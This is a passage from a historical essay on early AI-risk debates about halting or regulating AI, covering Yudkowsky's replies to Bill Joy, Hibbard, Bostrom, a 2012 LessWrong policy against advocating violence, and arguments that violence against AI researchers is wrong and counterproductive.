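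He also wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, because he thought a Friendly AI would help people control nanomachines more than success with nanotechnology would help them control AI.

His first objection to regulation was that a committee, or Congress, would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible. Nearly all the proposals he had heard were for unbreakable restraints, like Asimov's laws. He thought these were useless, because once an AI no longer wants to be Friendly, the effort has already failed. He also expected legislators to mistake the features he recommended for loopholes. A review board, he argued, would help only if at least one leading project understood the problem less well than the board did, and it would hinder every other project. Making any one theory official would also stop people from improving it.

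Officials also could not check compliance. An inspector can check whether a nanomachine encrypts its own blueprint, as the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommended, but not whether programmers have deceived themselves about their reasons for telling an AI that something is right. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code. Programmers who didn't understand modularity would write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project for themselves.

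Yudkowsky then turned to relinquishment, and named Joy. He distinguished AI and nanotechnology, which he called "catalytic", from cloning and genetically modified food. Opponents of cloning succeed if they keep it rare and expensive, he argued, but opponents of AI have to prevent anyone from ever developing it. Joy had written that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. If humanity could decide together not to develop AI, it could more easily decide to end world hunger. Even if most countries banned AI, Moore's law would bring it within reach of the countries that hadn't, then of smaller factions, and then of a lone hacker in a basement. He asked anyone who claimed to be able to stop Moore's law to get rid of the world's nuclear weapons first, as a test.

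Yudkowsky thought people kept proposing an impossible halt because they were flinching. In his view, people who hear of a threat run the other way, even when a slight change of course would be safer, and would rather do something harmful than do nothing. This may describe some people, but he gave no evidence that it described Joy, who had considered and rejected two alternatives before reaching his conclusion.

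Yudkowsky's last reason was that a failed campaign would do harm. If campaigners persuaded the public that AI was evil without changing the law, the institute would find it harder to teach researchers about Friendly AI. If they changed the law, AI projects would continue in secret, and the lead would pass to countries and groups that cared less about Friendliness. He did not expect the campaigners to notice these harms, because he thought people who can't accept a risk don't plan for failure.

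Selective support means picking a technology one likes and speeding it up. Even a small contribution to a favoured project helps a little, whereas a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has considerable political power. Yudkowsky favoured his own institute's project, and the chapter ends by recommending that readers support it. A halt would have stopped him too, so he had an interest in rejecting it apart from any concern about Luddites.

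He also wanted what a Friendly AI could bring, which he described as endless life and growth for every human being. He would have been reluctant to press a secret button that ended AI research, even though the chapter mostly argues about feasibility.

The chapter does show concern for the reputation of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky openly feared that if the public disapproved of AI, Friendly AI would be "tarred with the same brush", and that a "technophobic panic" would produce unworkable laws. He didn't worry that anyone would take him for a Luddite. He used the word for other people, who he said would "scream their heads off" about the first AI with a conscience.

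One passage comes closer to expressing a fear of association. Yudkowsky wrote that some advocates of relinquishment used unethical tactics and promoted "blind hatred", and that any growth of the movement would bring more of this. He didn't say which tactics he meant, and he conceded that it would be unfair to treat them as part of the proposal. The passage comes at the end of a long list of reasons and concerns the harm such people do rather than how he would look beside them, though someone worried about being associated with them might also write it.

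### When a halt is worth attempting

Yudkowsky had tried out part of this argument on the Extropians list. In April 2001 another member, Eugene Leitl, openly sided with Joy there. He asked whether the other members habitually let their children play Russian roulette and said Joy was "right on the money", though his own request was more modest: "just hold the horses until we're ready."

In his reply of 30 April, Yudkowsky told Leitl that he had an understandable "allergy" to risks that threaten the whole planet, but didn't call him a Luddite. Yudkowsky wrote that people should try to minimise such risks because nobody can eliminate them, and that those who can't tolerate any risk will choose badly. They will prefer a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to the certainty of a 20% risk. He called this "the basic emotional driver" of Joy's proposal. He argued that Joy treated a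 60% risk and a 20% risk as the same total disaster, and so would gamble on a halt even if failure meant that rogue groups developed AI in secret.

With those numbers, attempting a halt carries a risk of 0.99 × 60%, or 59.4%, nearly three times the risk of going ahead. This result depends mostly on the assumption that a halt has only a 1% chance of succeeding. A little algebra shows how high that chance would have to be for the attempt to be the safer choice.

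Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if people go ahead, *r*₀ the risk after a successful halt, and *r*₁ the risk after a failed one. If the halt succeeds with probability *p*, attempting it carries a risk of *p r*₀ + (1 − *p*) *r*₁. As long as a failed halt is worse than going ahead and a successful one is better, the attempt is the safer choice only if

*p* > (*r*₁ − *r*) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀).

In Yudkowsky's example this is (60 − 20) / (60 − 0), or two thirds. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody knew any of these numbers and it leaves out partial success and any good that AI might do. It still helps show which assumptions matter.

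| Assumption | *r* | *r*₀ | *r*₁ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message | 20% | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| The similar example in *Creating Friendly AI* | 20% | 0% | 90% | 78% |
| A failed halt does only a little harm | 20% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Going ahead is much more dangerous | 50% | 0% | 60% | 17% |
| The halt is temporary and halves the risk | 20% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
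| Even a failed halt gains useful time | 20% | 0% | 15% | any chance will do |

The chance of success needed to justify a halt falls steeply if going ahead is nearly as dangerous as a failed halt. Kurzweil had put humanity's odds of survival at slightly better than even, though he was considering all the new technologies together. Someone who accepted his figure for AI, and Yudkowsky's 60% risk for a failed halt, should attempt a halt even if it had only a one-in-six chance of success. Yudkowsky came to support a worldwide halt two decades later, after growing far more pessimistic about going ahead.

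The threshold also depends on how bad a failed halt would be. Yudkowsky assumed that a failed halt would triple the risk, because secret groups with faster computers would take over AI development. But a halt might also fail with milder results. Most countries might comply, most researchers might find other work, and AI might arrive some years late with a better theory of safety. A failed halt could then be less dangerous than no halt, and the attempt would be worthwhile however unlikely it was to succeed.

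A temporary halt needs a better chance of success than a permanent one, because some of the danger remains when the work resumes. All else being equal, this counts against Leitl's proposal. But a temporary halt is also easier to achieve and less likely to make people continue the work in secret, so the other numbers would probably change too.

Yudkowsky's charge against Joy is only partly fair. Joy hardly considered what would happen if relinquishment failed, which is a serious omission. But he never said he would accept any odds to avoid a risk, and he asked for inspections because he knew people might cheat. Yudkowsky ended by refusing to slow down unless Leitl could explain why slowing down would reduce risk, in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase risk. That puts the whole burden of proof on those who urge caution, although Yudkowsky had invented his own figures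 for the sake of argument.

The message to fellow transhumanists and the book for the public give much the same reasons, six weeks apart. If Yudkowsky had secretly sympathised with Joy and disowned him in print, some of that sympathy should have appeared on the list, even though outsiders could read it.

### Hibbard's case for a public movement

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed that a halt was impossible but still wanted a political campaign. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained that the institute had ignored politics. The most dangerous AIs, he wrote, would run on computers that cost five billion dollars, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. The corporations and governments that owned them would give them their own values, which meant profit for corporations and political and military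 power for governments. Researchers with good intentions couldn't prevent this, because their employers could buy their discoveries and governments could seize them.

Hibbard concluded that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could make these organisations protect everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as governments already regulated cars, household chemicals and pollution. When the institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, he wrote one.

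Yudkowsky replied within a day. He thought the danger was that people would destroy the world by accident, so it hardly mattered whose values they intended to give the AI. In his view, anyone who understood the problem well enough to give an AI any particular set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, while people without that understanding would be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", because they would get something they never intended. He also said he couldn't write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them themselves.

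He then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them. They included the assumptions that AIs are tools that serve their users' goals, that they will improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that government employees can look at a design and tell whether it's safe. He expected one AI to improve itself very rapidly and outpace everything else. If AI improved more slowly, he was prepared to treat it as "ordinary politics".

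Hibbard was right about who would own the largest systems, since leading AI models now run in data centres that only very large companies can afford. Yudkowsky's point that the owners might not get the values they intended applies whoever owns them. But his answer also suggests a kind of regulation he didn't discuss, which is to limit the size of computers. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people with enough computing power might produce an AI without understanding it. Officials can count chips even if they can't judge an AI's morality, and chip factories are few, expensive and hard to hide. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea of stopping Moore's law, but limiting the size of computers is less drastic.

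This exchange is a better test of the fear of association than the argument with Joy, because Hibbard wasn't asking anyone to give up AI. He compared AI rules to rules for cars, and a campaign for them would have been unlikely to draw comparisons with Kaczynski. Yudkowsky still rejected the campaign, for reasons based on his model of AI, and said nothing about how it would look. Hibbard's explanation was that the institute's members had contempt for the general public and therefore for democracy. He said they reminded him of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. That is unkind, but people who distrust the public's judgement do have a reason to avoid a public campaign, whatever they think of Luddites.

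### Bostrom and differential technological development

Nick Bostrom, by contrast, wanted more public discussion. He presented an early version of his paper on threats to humanity's survival at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In his announcement, published in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he assured readers that the point was "not to welter in gloom and doom". Despite this disclaimer about tone, he didn't tone down the paper.

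Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, put the chance of a disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects at no less than 25%. He considered a badly programmed superintelligence one of the most likely causes. He asked for more research and for public awareness, so that "constructive political debate" could begin.

Nick Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. His reasons were more specific than Yudkowsky's. The world contained many independent powers and relatively little surveillance, and some technologies needed neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a small leak does little damage, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned product is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

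Bostrom argued that people can't choose which technologies will exist, so they should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called this differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, people would promote vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

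Differential technological development is closer to Joy's position than it first appears, because half of it is holding technologies back. If delaying a weapon by ten years gives people time to develop a vaccine, then a ban that lasts only ten years is a success. The principle doesn't determine whether a given technology should be slowed down or sped up, and AI could fall into either group.

Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He accepted that it was dangerous, but argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could then help them with everything else. He also argued that having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Sooner is better if AI's dangers are the same whenever it arrives, but later may be better if people can reduce those dangers by preparing. Like Yudkowsky, who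 preferred the same order, Bostrom didn't compare the two effects.

Bostrom also had a reason to reject permanent relinquishment even if it could work. Under his definition, a civilisation that stops developing for ever has suffered an existential disaster, because it never realises its potential. Joy's proposal, if enforced perfectly and permanently, would therefore count as one of the catastrophes the paper is about. A temporary halt wouldn't, except possibly one that lasted until nearly everyone alive had died. Bostrom noted that some people would count even a good outcome after such a halt as a disaster, and he left that question open.

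Bostrom shows little sign in this paper of being afraid to look extreme. He imagined that a laboratory had just built an advanced nanotechnological assembler, before anyone had a defence against dangerous replicators. He wanted strict temporary limits on the use of assemblers. If a country still refused them after all attempts at persuasion, he thought other countries should threaten or use force, including a pre-emptive strike, which was more drastic than anything Joy had asked for. Bostrom thanked Joy for discussions of the paper, and thanked him again six years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

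The passage on assemblers also shows that Bostrom thought countries could hold back a technology for a time if the danger was clear enough. He didn't consider holding back AI in the same way, presumably because he expected AI to be part of the defence.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, or most legislators or countries, to go along. A unanimous strategy fails if one small group refuses. He thought speeding up a good technology was local, slowing down a bad one was majoritarian and difficult, and halting it usually required unanimity, which he considered impossible.

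He illustrated the last case with a deck of cards. If each new AI project is a card, and one card in the deck destroys the world, someone who keeps dealing will eventually turn it over. Persuading most players to be careful doesn't help, because the others keep dealing. The only way out is for an early project to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to stop the game.

The chapter is less hostile to politics than *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky wrote that if no single AI could do worldwide damage, legislation might help, for example by making researchers publish their plans for Friendliness or by penalising those whose AIs caused harm. He also asked readers to consider how much they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, instead of whether to develop it at all.

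He avoided campaigns mainly because a movement takes decades and a great deal of luck, and history books mostly record the few that succeeded. He advised people not to start one unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and warned that even one life wouldn't be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for research would be hard, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world. This reasoning can explain the lack of a public campaign without assuming that he feared embarrassment, and it was reasonable for an organisation with a handful of staff.

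The classification depends on the claim that small groups can build AI. If building it takes the resources of a government or a giant company, only a few actors need to agree to stop, and a halt becomes a majoritarian strategy or something easier. A newcomer to an online discussion of the institute's work later raised this objection. To the newcomer, banning AI research seemed to fall somewhere between phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals and stopping global warming in difficulty, and so seemed easier than solving deep philosophical problems with no margin for error. The newcomer thought it might be enough to persuade the leaders of a few countries, such as the United States and China.

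The replies mostly repeated the infeasibility argument. One said that any smart kid in a basement would eventually be able to build an AI, and only total surveillance could prevent it. The newcomer suspected another motive, that the institute's supporters found philosophy more fun than building political coalitions. This is a plausible addition to the usual explanations, because the institute attracted people who liked mathematics and philosophy, and they may have overrated the plan that needed those skills.

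### The institute's 2010 paper and the survey of 2014

By 2010 the institute wanted academics to take it seriously, and it published a short introduction to its ideas, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). Yudkowsky and his colleagues dealt with Joy's proposal in two paragraphs. They wrote that worry about AI had led some commentators, "such as Sun co-founder Bill Joy", to suggest regulating and restricting the technology worldwide. They replied that well-designed AI could help cure diseases and reduce the danger of nuclear war, and that these benefits, together with the competitive advantages of having AI, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. For these reasons, they wrote, the institute had chosen to promote Friendly AI.

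A few lines can't settle the question, and the inference introduced by "thus" is a large one, because a treaty that is difficult to enforce may still be worth having, as the calculation above shows. But the paper treats Joy politely and no longer attributes his view to a flinch. It also recommends research on international cooperation, and on how to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. Yudkowsky had used that concern to argue against a ban in 2001, while this paper uses it to argue that governments should cooperate.

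The institute was worried about sounding like a film plot. The paper opens with a section headed "What We're (Not) About", in which the institute promises rational analysis instead of storytelling. It then dismisses the idea of a robot rebellion as "the stuff of science fiction". Nothing in the paper suggests that the institute also worried about sounding like Joy.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both at the institute, wrote a chapter on the "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve themselves. They ended it with advice on making a controlled explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one. That goal doesn't include having no explosion at all. Writers who start from it never have to reject a halt, so they leave no evidence of why they didn't call for one.

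Two years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) gave the subject its fullest treatment in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of human intellectual tasks. They traced relinquishment from Samuel Butler, who called for a "war to the death" against machines in 1863, through Joy to the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

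McKibben had given examples of societies that gave up technologies. China stopped its great sea voyages in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries later abandoned the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They also argued that DDT and the ozone-destroying chemicals had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably doesn't. They found no precedent for permanently giving up a technology with as many uses as AGI, and concluded that relinquishment was not a viable proposal.

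The Japanese example is better than Sotala and Yampolskiy allowed. A country that gives up guns for two centuries hasn't given them up "for good", but a delay that long would be very useful if people spent it learning how to make AI safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy asked whether anyone had relinquished such a technology permanently, a standard that a proposal like Leitl's didn't need to meet. Joy's critics had usually applied the same standard.

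Sotala and Yampolskiy came to a different conclusion about regulation, although they thought it had many of the same problems. Nobody had defined dangerous AGI clearly enough to write a law. Developers could work in secret more easily than people who build nuclear weapons, and a single country's refusal might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers who thought the fears were overblown might also obey the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose. Even so, they were "generally supportive" of regulation, because governments had managed to regulate many technologies internationally and because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

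Even if regulation and relinquishment share the same difficulties, regulation can do some good when it is incomplete, which is part of the reason it gets support and relinquishment doesn't. Nothing in the survey's discussion of relinquishment suggests that a worse reputation also counted against it. The survey calmly reviews the view that humanity's extinction wouldn't matter as long as the machines that replaced us were better than we are. Writers who were prepared to discuss that in a physics journal were unlikely to be afraid of being associated with Butler or Joy.

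### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much larger readership, and its chapter on strategy addresses the question his 2002 paper had left open. He distinguished two kinds of risk. A "state risk", such as the danger of an asteroid strike, grows the longer people are exposed to it. A "step risk" comes with a single transition, and waiting doesn't increase it. Developing superintelligence is mostly a step risk, and preparing for it may make it safer.

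This makes it possible to estimate how much risk a delay adds. Suppose that all other dangers together carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and that superintelligence would remove them. A twenty-year delay then adds about two percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile if the extra preparation lowers the risk of the transition by more than that, for example from 20% to 17%. The numbers are again only an illustration, but by this reasoning the case for having AI early, which Yudkowsky had made in 2001 and Bostrom in 2002, depends on how much people can learn while they wait. The book treats slowing the development of superintelligence as a policy with arguments for and against it.

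Bostrom still doubted that anyone could stop it. His technological completion conjecture, as defined in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, holds that people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development doesn't cease. Since a halt is an attempt to make some of that development cease, the conjecture can't show that a halt is impossible. It implies only that halting one project, or one country's projects, doesn't prevent the technology for ever.

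He was also suspicious of how scientists used the infeasibility argument. He observed that when someone proposes to cut funding for a dangerous line of research, researchers object that others will do the work anyway. They rarely say so when someone proposes to increase their funding, though the work would presumably get done without the increase too. He suggested that one explanation was self-interest, by which he meant money rather than fear of the Luddite label.

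Near the end of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down carefully, leave the room and find an adult. But there are many children, each with a trigger, and Bostrom thought one of them was almost certain to press it. He thus accepted that stopping would be right if everyone could be relied on to stop. In 2001, Yudkowsky had called the wish to stop a flinch.

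## Talk of violence in the AI risk community, 2010 to 2012

In 2010, four years before Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, readers were telling Ben Goertzel that he might kill everyone. Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence. He was on friendly terms with the Singularity Institute, which had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008 and had made him its director of research for a time. He still advised it in 2010.

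### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

That autumn Goertzel wrote about his project on his blog, and people influenced by the institute left many comments saying they hoped it would fail. One told him that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection with the institute, but others sent similar messages, some by private email.

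In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had never found a careful argument for it, so he assembled one with four premises from what he had heard and read. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. Third, an AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene, in a "hard takeoff". Fourth, unless its design is provably friendly, such a system will probably not respect people's right to exist.

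Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others. Human values had changed throughout history, and he thought them fairly robust. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had obviously become as intelligent as a very clever human. He expected progress to that point to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof would depend on current physics and on an exact definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He wrote that showing a disaster is possible "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

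He thought the idea would do harm if more people believed it, because anyone who fully accepted it would neither build AGI nor publish theories of how to build it. Humanity would then lose a technology that could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous inventions. He turned the Holocaust comment around, saying that people who held back beneficial AGI were "killing my grandma". He didn't predict bans or attacks on researchers, but others who followed these debates did at times fear that panicked governments would shut the field down or that militants would take up arms against its researchers.

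Goertzel thought a halt was impossible whatever "Bill Joy or Jaron Lanier or Bill McKibben" wrote, but his own plan allowed for one. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity would then decide what to do next, and one option he listed was to pause AGI development because of the risks. If people could agree to pause then, a voluntary halt is possible in principle, and the dispute is about when the evidence would justify one.

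Members of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded the year before, took up the post in a thread of the same name, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), and argued about whether the claim was true. One member thought that a mind needs empathy to become very intelligent, because without it the mind would miss the gains from cooperation. Another cited comparative advantage, as Hal Finney had done against Joy ten years earlier. Others answered that the principle assumes the stronger party can't take the weaker one apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces.

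The institute also continued to treat Goertzel as a colleague. In January 2012 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened a public debate with him, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, by listing what they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and that technology could prevent it. People don't behave this way toward someone they regard as the perpetrator of a genocide. The commenter who mentioned the Holocaust hadn't asked anyone to hurt Goertzel either, but most people believe that force against the Nazis was justified, so the comparison implied that force against Goertzel might be justified too.

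### The LessWrong policy

In December 2012 a member of LessWrong published a post that, according to one reader, advocated violence "in an obvious and direct way" against specific, real people. The post may have had nothing to do with AI, since one comment seems to summarize it as a question about deaths from tobacco. The author withdrew it after other members objected.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *New censorship against hypothetical violence*, then proposed letting moderators delete any post or comment that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups. Philosophers' examples about imaginary people on trolley tracks could stay. A broader clause would let moderators delete posts that advocated breaking laws "actually enforced against middle-class people", such as kidnapping laws but not marijuana laws.

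His main reasons for the first clause were that talking about such violence makes it more probable and "makes LW look bad". He added that many other message boards had similar rules and had come to no harm. For the second clause, he again cited how the site would look. He also argued that discussing a crime on the public internet is always a mistake, because discussion promotes the crime if it is a bad idea and does more harm than good even if it is somehow a good one.

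Both clauses mention reputation, but the announcement never says that violence is wrong. Yudkowsky may have thought this too obvious to say. He also told members that he wasn't asking whether they liked the policy, because they probably had "a different cost function from people who are held responsible for how LW looks". He wanted to hear only about consequences he had overlooked.

Some members found this emphasis on public relations disturbing. One was troubled that the site's leaders had no better reason for refusing to discuss whether violence was a good idea. Another proposed a replacement rule that members don't contemplate violence against identifiable people "because we're not assholes". A third member did not share these concerns and supposed that, at worst, the posts would probably put off donors. This member wrote that it must be hard enough to raise money for a "fanfic-writing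 apocalypse cult" without adding the word "violent". Yudkowsky was then writing a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction.

A defender of the policy, apparently Yudkowsky himself, gave a moral reason for it in the comments, writing that people who were the subject of such hypotheticals "would justly have a right to complain". But this was part of a complaint about reputation, in which he wrote that "idiots" kept claiming that the institute's ideas should encourage violence against AI researchers, although nobody at the institute had raised this even as a hypothetical. He argued that a clear policy would let the institute point out that it deleted such talk and that its critics were the ones spreading it. Somebody asked whether the rule would cover a discussion of forcing an AI researcher to keep work from the military. The reply was that it would, and that the proposal was a bad idea that would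 only help people who argued that a belief "leads to violence and is therefore false".

Someone in the argument had evidently also mentioned an alarming message sent to Goertzel. The same defender suspected that its writer was an opponent of the institute spelling out what its views "would imply", since someone who sincerely favoured violence would hardly write to Goertzel, who was known not to believe in the danger. This reasoning is weak, because people who feared Goertzel's project had already written to him in 2010. The defender added that everyone slightly famous gets such letters, and that choosing which ones to complain about in public "is not a neutral act". His suspicion does show that he thought opponents could use the association with violence in a dispute over whether AI was dangerous.

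Another commenter wrote that LessWrong attracted "would-be unabombers of varying level of dedication". The commenter doesn't seem to have offered any evidence when challenged. But extropians had compared Joy to the Unabomber in 2000, and now someone in the community had made the same comparison about its own readers.

Many objectors accepted Yudkowsky's aim but disputed his method. Members warned that censorship would itself look bad, and that outsiders would take a rule as proof that the site was full of people advocating violence. Readers may also assume that moderators who delete some posts endorse the rest. One member asked how a blogger should respond to a reader who calls for killing Jews, and thought that refuting the reader would show the blogger's disagreement more convincingly than deleting the comment.

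Other members complained that the rule was vague. They asked whether it covered war, revolution, corporal punishment or abortion, and what it would have forbidden 250 years earlier, when helping slaves to escape was a crime. A defender replied that an organisation of abolitionists would still have been right to stop its members from shouting their plans in the town square. This is a reason to ban the sharing of plans, but Yudkowsky's rule also allowed moderators to delete arguments that breaking a law would be right.

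Members also disagreed about whether talking about violence makes it more likely. One thought the crowd could correct "wacky violent loners", who need other people's perspective, but another knew of a reader who had seriously considered suicide because of an earlier discussion on the site. That is one anecdote about a different kind of violence, but it supports Yudkowsky's first reason, and it means his concern about consequences wasn't just a cover for his concern about appearances.

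### From extreme stakes to extreme acts

The thread was about a problem with every serious warning of extinction. If a technology will probably kill everyone, almost anything that stops it seems justified. Outsiders have often accused the community of reasoning this way. Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* accuses some people in these circles of having "flirted with the idea of targeted assassinations of AI researchers". After the attacks of 2026, Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology*, an opinion article, argued that consistent utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences, would eventually find petitions inadequate. It also acknowledged that prominent figures in the movement condemned the violence.

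A critic of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong compared it to someone who claims, without justification, that a button on a stranger's phone will set off a bomb. The critic argued that if bystanders then smash the stranger's face into the ground, the person who made the claim is to blame, even without having called for violence. This is a fair criticism of people who raise alarms carelessly, but if there is good reason to think the bomb is real, keeping quiet is worse. The comparison therefore supports having strong evidence before giving a warning, a point Goertzel also made in his complaint.

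The argument from high stakes to violence also assumes that violence would make the catastrophe less likely. If the risk of extinction is *r* without an attack and *r*′ after one, and *N* people are alive, the expected number of lives saved is *N*(*r* − *r*′). A larger *N* magnifies the result but can't turn a loss into a gain. With about seven billion people alive in 2012, an attack that raised the risk by one percentage point would have added 70 million expected deaths. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a later post, makes the same point about a rise from 98% to 99%, where even people who are almost certain of doom have a great deal left to lose.

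There are good reasons to expect a loss from violence. In 2012 researchers in many countries were working on AI and publishing their results, so an attack on one of them would have left the others to continue, probably more secretly. Yudkowsky had argued since 2001 that a ban would leave AI to the people who ignored it. That argument is much stronger against an attacker, who can't make anyone else stop, than against a treaty that most countries obey. A commenter in the 2012 thread observed that small groups turn to violence because it is one of their few ways to cause a big change, but that they rarely get the change they wanted. Kaczynski's 17 years of bombings fit this description, since computing advanced rapidly throughout.

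Some readers of Yudkowsky's *Only law can prevent extinction* (2026) questioned the evidence that violence fails. They objected that successful violent groups frighten people out of criticising them, and that few scholars want to publish a paper showing that violent protest works. These doubts about the research are reasonable, but frightening people into silence wouldn't help to stop AI. A lasting halt needs companies and governments to stop together and let others check that they have. They would have to trust the people proposing the halt, and would be unlikely to open their laboratories to a movement that had attacked their staff.

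A case against violence that rests only on whether it works is still unsatisfying because it makes the wrongness of murder depend on a forecast, as the members who objected to Yudkowsky's reasons had noticed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) avoided this problem in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writing that violence damages the cause of those who use it but also "would be immoral even if it were effective".

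A rule against killing is most useful when someone feels sure that this case is the exception. People who reach that conclusion are usually wrong, and they can't tell by introspection whether they are. In 2010, for example, some people sincerely believed that Goertzel's OpenCog project would kill everyone if it succeeded, but it never came close to human-level intelligence. Anyone who had hurt him to save the world would have hurt an innocent man and saved nobody. Yudkowsky wrote that people should answer a bad argument with a counterargument and never with a bullet, without exception.

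None of this rules out force by governments. Bostrom had been willing to accept a pre-emptive strike by states against a country that refused limits on nanotechnology. *You can't trust violence*, a later post on LessWrong, separates a state that enforces a law against dangerous AI from a private person who attacks a company. A state answers to courts and, in a democracy, to voters, and it can announce a rule in advance so people can obey it. States can misuse force too, but supporting a treaty with inspections and penalties doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bomber.

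### Whether the policy discouraged talk of a halt

The 2012 thread is much more direct evidence of fear of association than anything in the replies to Joy. People close to the institute said openly that talk of violence would damage its reputation, and they wanted moderators to delete posts partly for that reason. But they feared a link with violence, and the rule didn't forbid anyone to argue that AI research should stop or to propose legal action such as a petition, a boycott or a campaign for a treaty. Its second clause might have barred proposals to blockade a laboratory, which can be a form of peaceful protest.

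Yudkowsky apparently wrote in one reply in the thread that a post would be acceptable if it came with a request to "write him and ask him to shut down". If the post didn't specify the recommended action, moderators would have to judge it by the rest of its language. He was willing to host a demand that a particular person stop what he was doing, as long as nobody could mistake it for a threat.

Members had also discussed stopping AI quite freely that March, in a strategy thread called *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012). The opening post asked how people concerned about AI should deal with governments, and whether bad publicity was possible for their cause. A researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford thought that attempts to stop people from building dangerous AI were "unlikely to succeed", and preferred to give companies useful safety advice instead of "nagging them all the time". He suggested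 steering developers towards "oracle" AIs, which would only answer questions. Another member replied that the right thing might be to push developers "to not build an AGI at all". A third worried that safety guidelines for oracles would make it harder to argue against AGI in general.

The Oxford researcher wanted to make the study of existential risks more respectable, and wrote that anything that made the subject look "like an area for cranks" was bad publicity. But in that discussion, the reason he gave for not trying to stop AI was the low chance of success, and nobody answered the proposal to push for no AGI by calling it Luddite or dangerous.

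The policy may still have made some members more cautious about proposing a halt. Several predicted that it would discourage unusual opinions, and there is no record of the posts people decided not to write. But the institute had first argued against a halt eleven years before the 2012 policy, so the policy can't explain its position. The institute also kept saying that unfriendly AI would probably kill everyone, the claim that its critics thought implied violence. It could have stopped saying this if its main concern had been to avoid being associated with violence.

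## The Luddite Award and the open letter of 2015

In 2012 an Oxford researcher on LessWrong worried about anything that made the study of existential risk look like an area for cranks. By January 2015 the subject had attracted more respectable people. Over a long weekend that month, the founders of the AI company DeepMind met Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave one of the opening talks. Robin Hanson, who in 2000 had called Joy's essay a sermon, sat on a panel about the economy.

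The Future of Life Institute organised the meeting. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded the non-profit with four others the year before. The open letter that came out of the meeting called for research and did not mention slowing down. Even so, by the end of the year a Washington think tank had put people who warned about AI on its list of Luddites.

### Keeping the press out of Puerto Rico

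In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recalls that his co-founder Meia Chita-Tegmark wanted a positive name for the institute, as different as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". The aim of the meeting was to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that researchers would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once.

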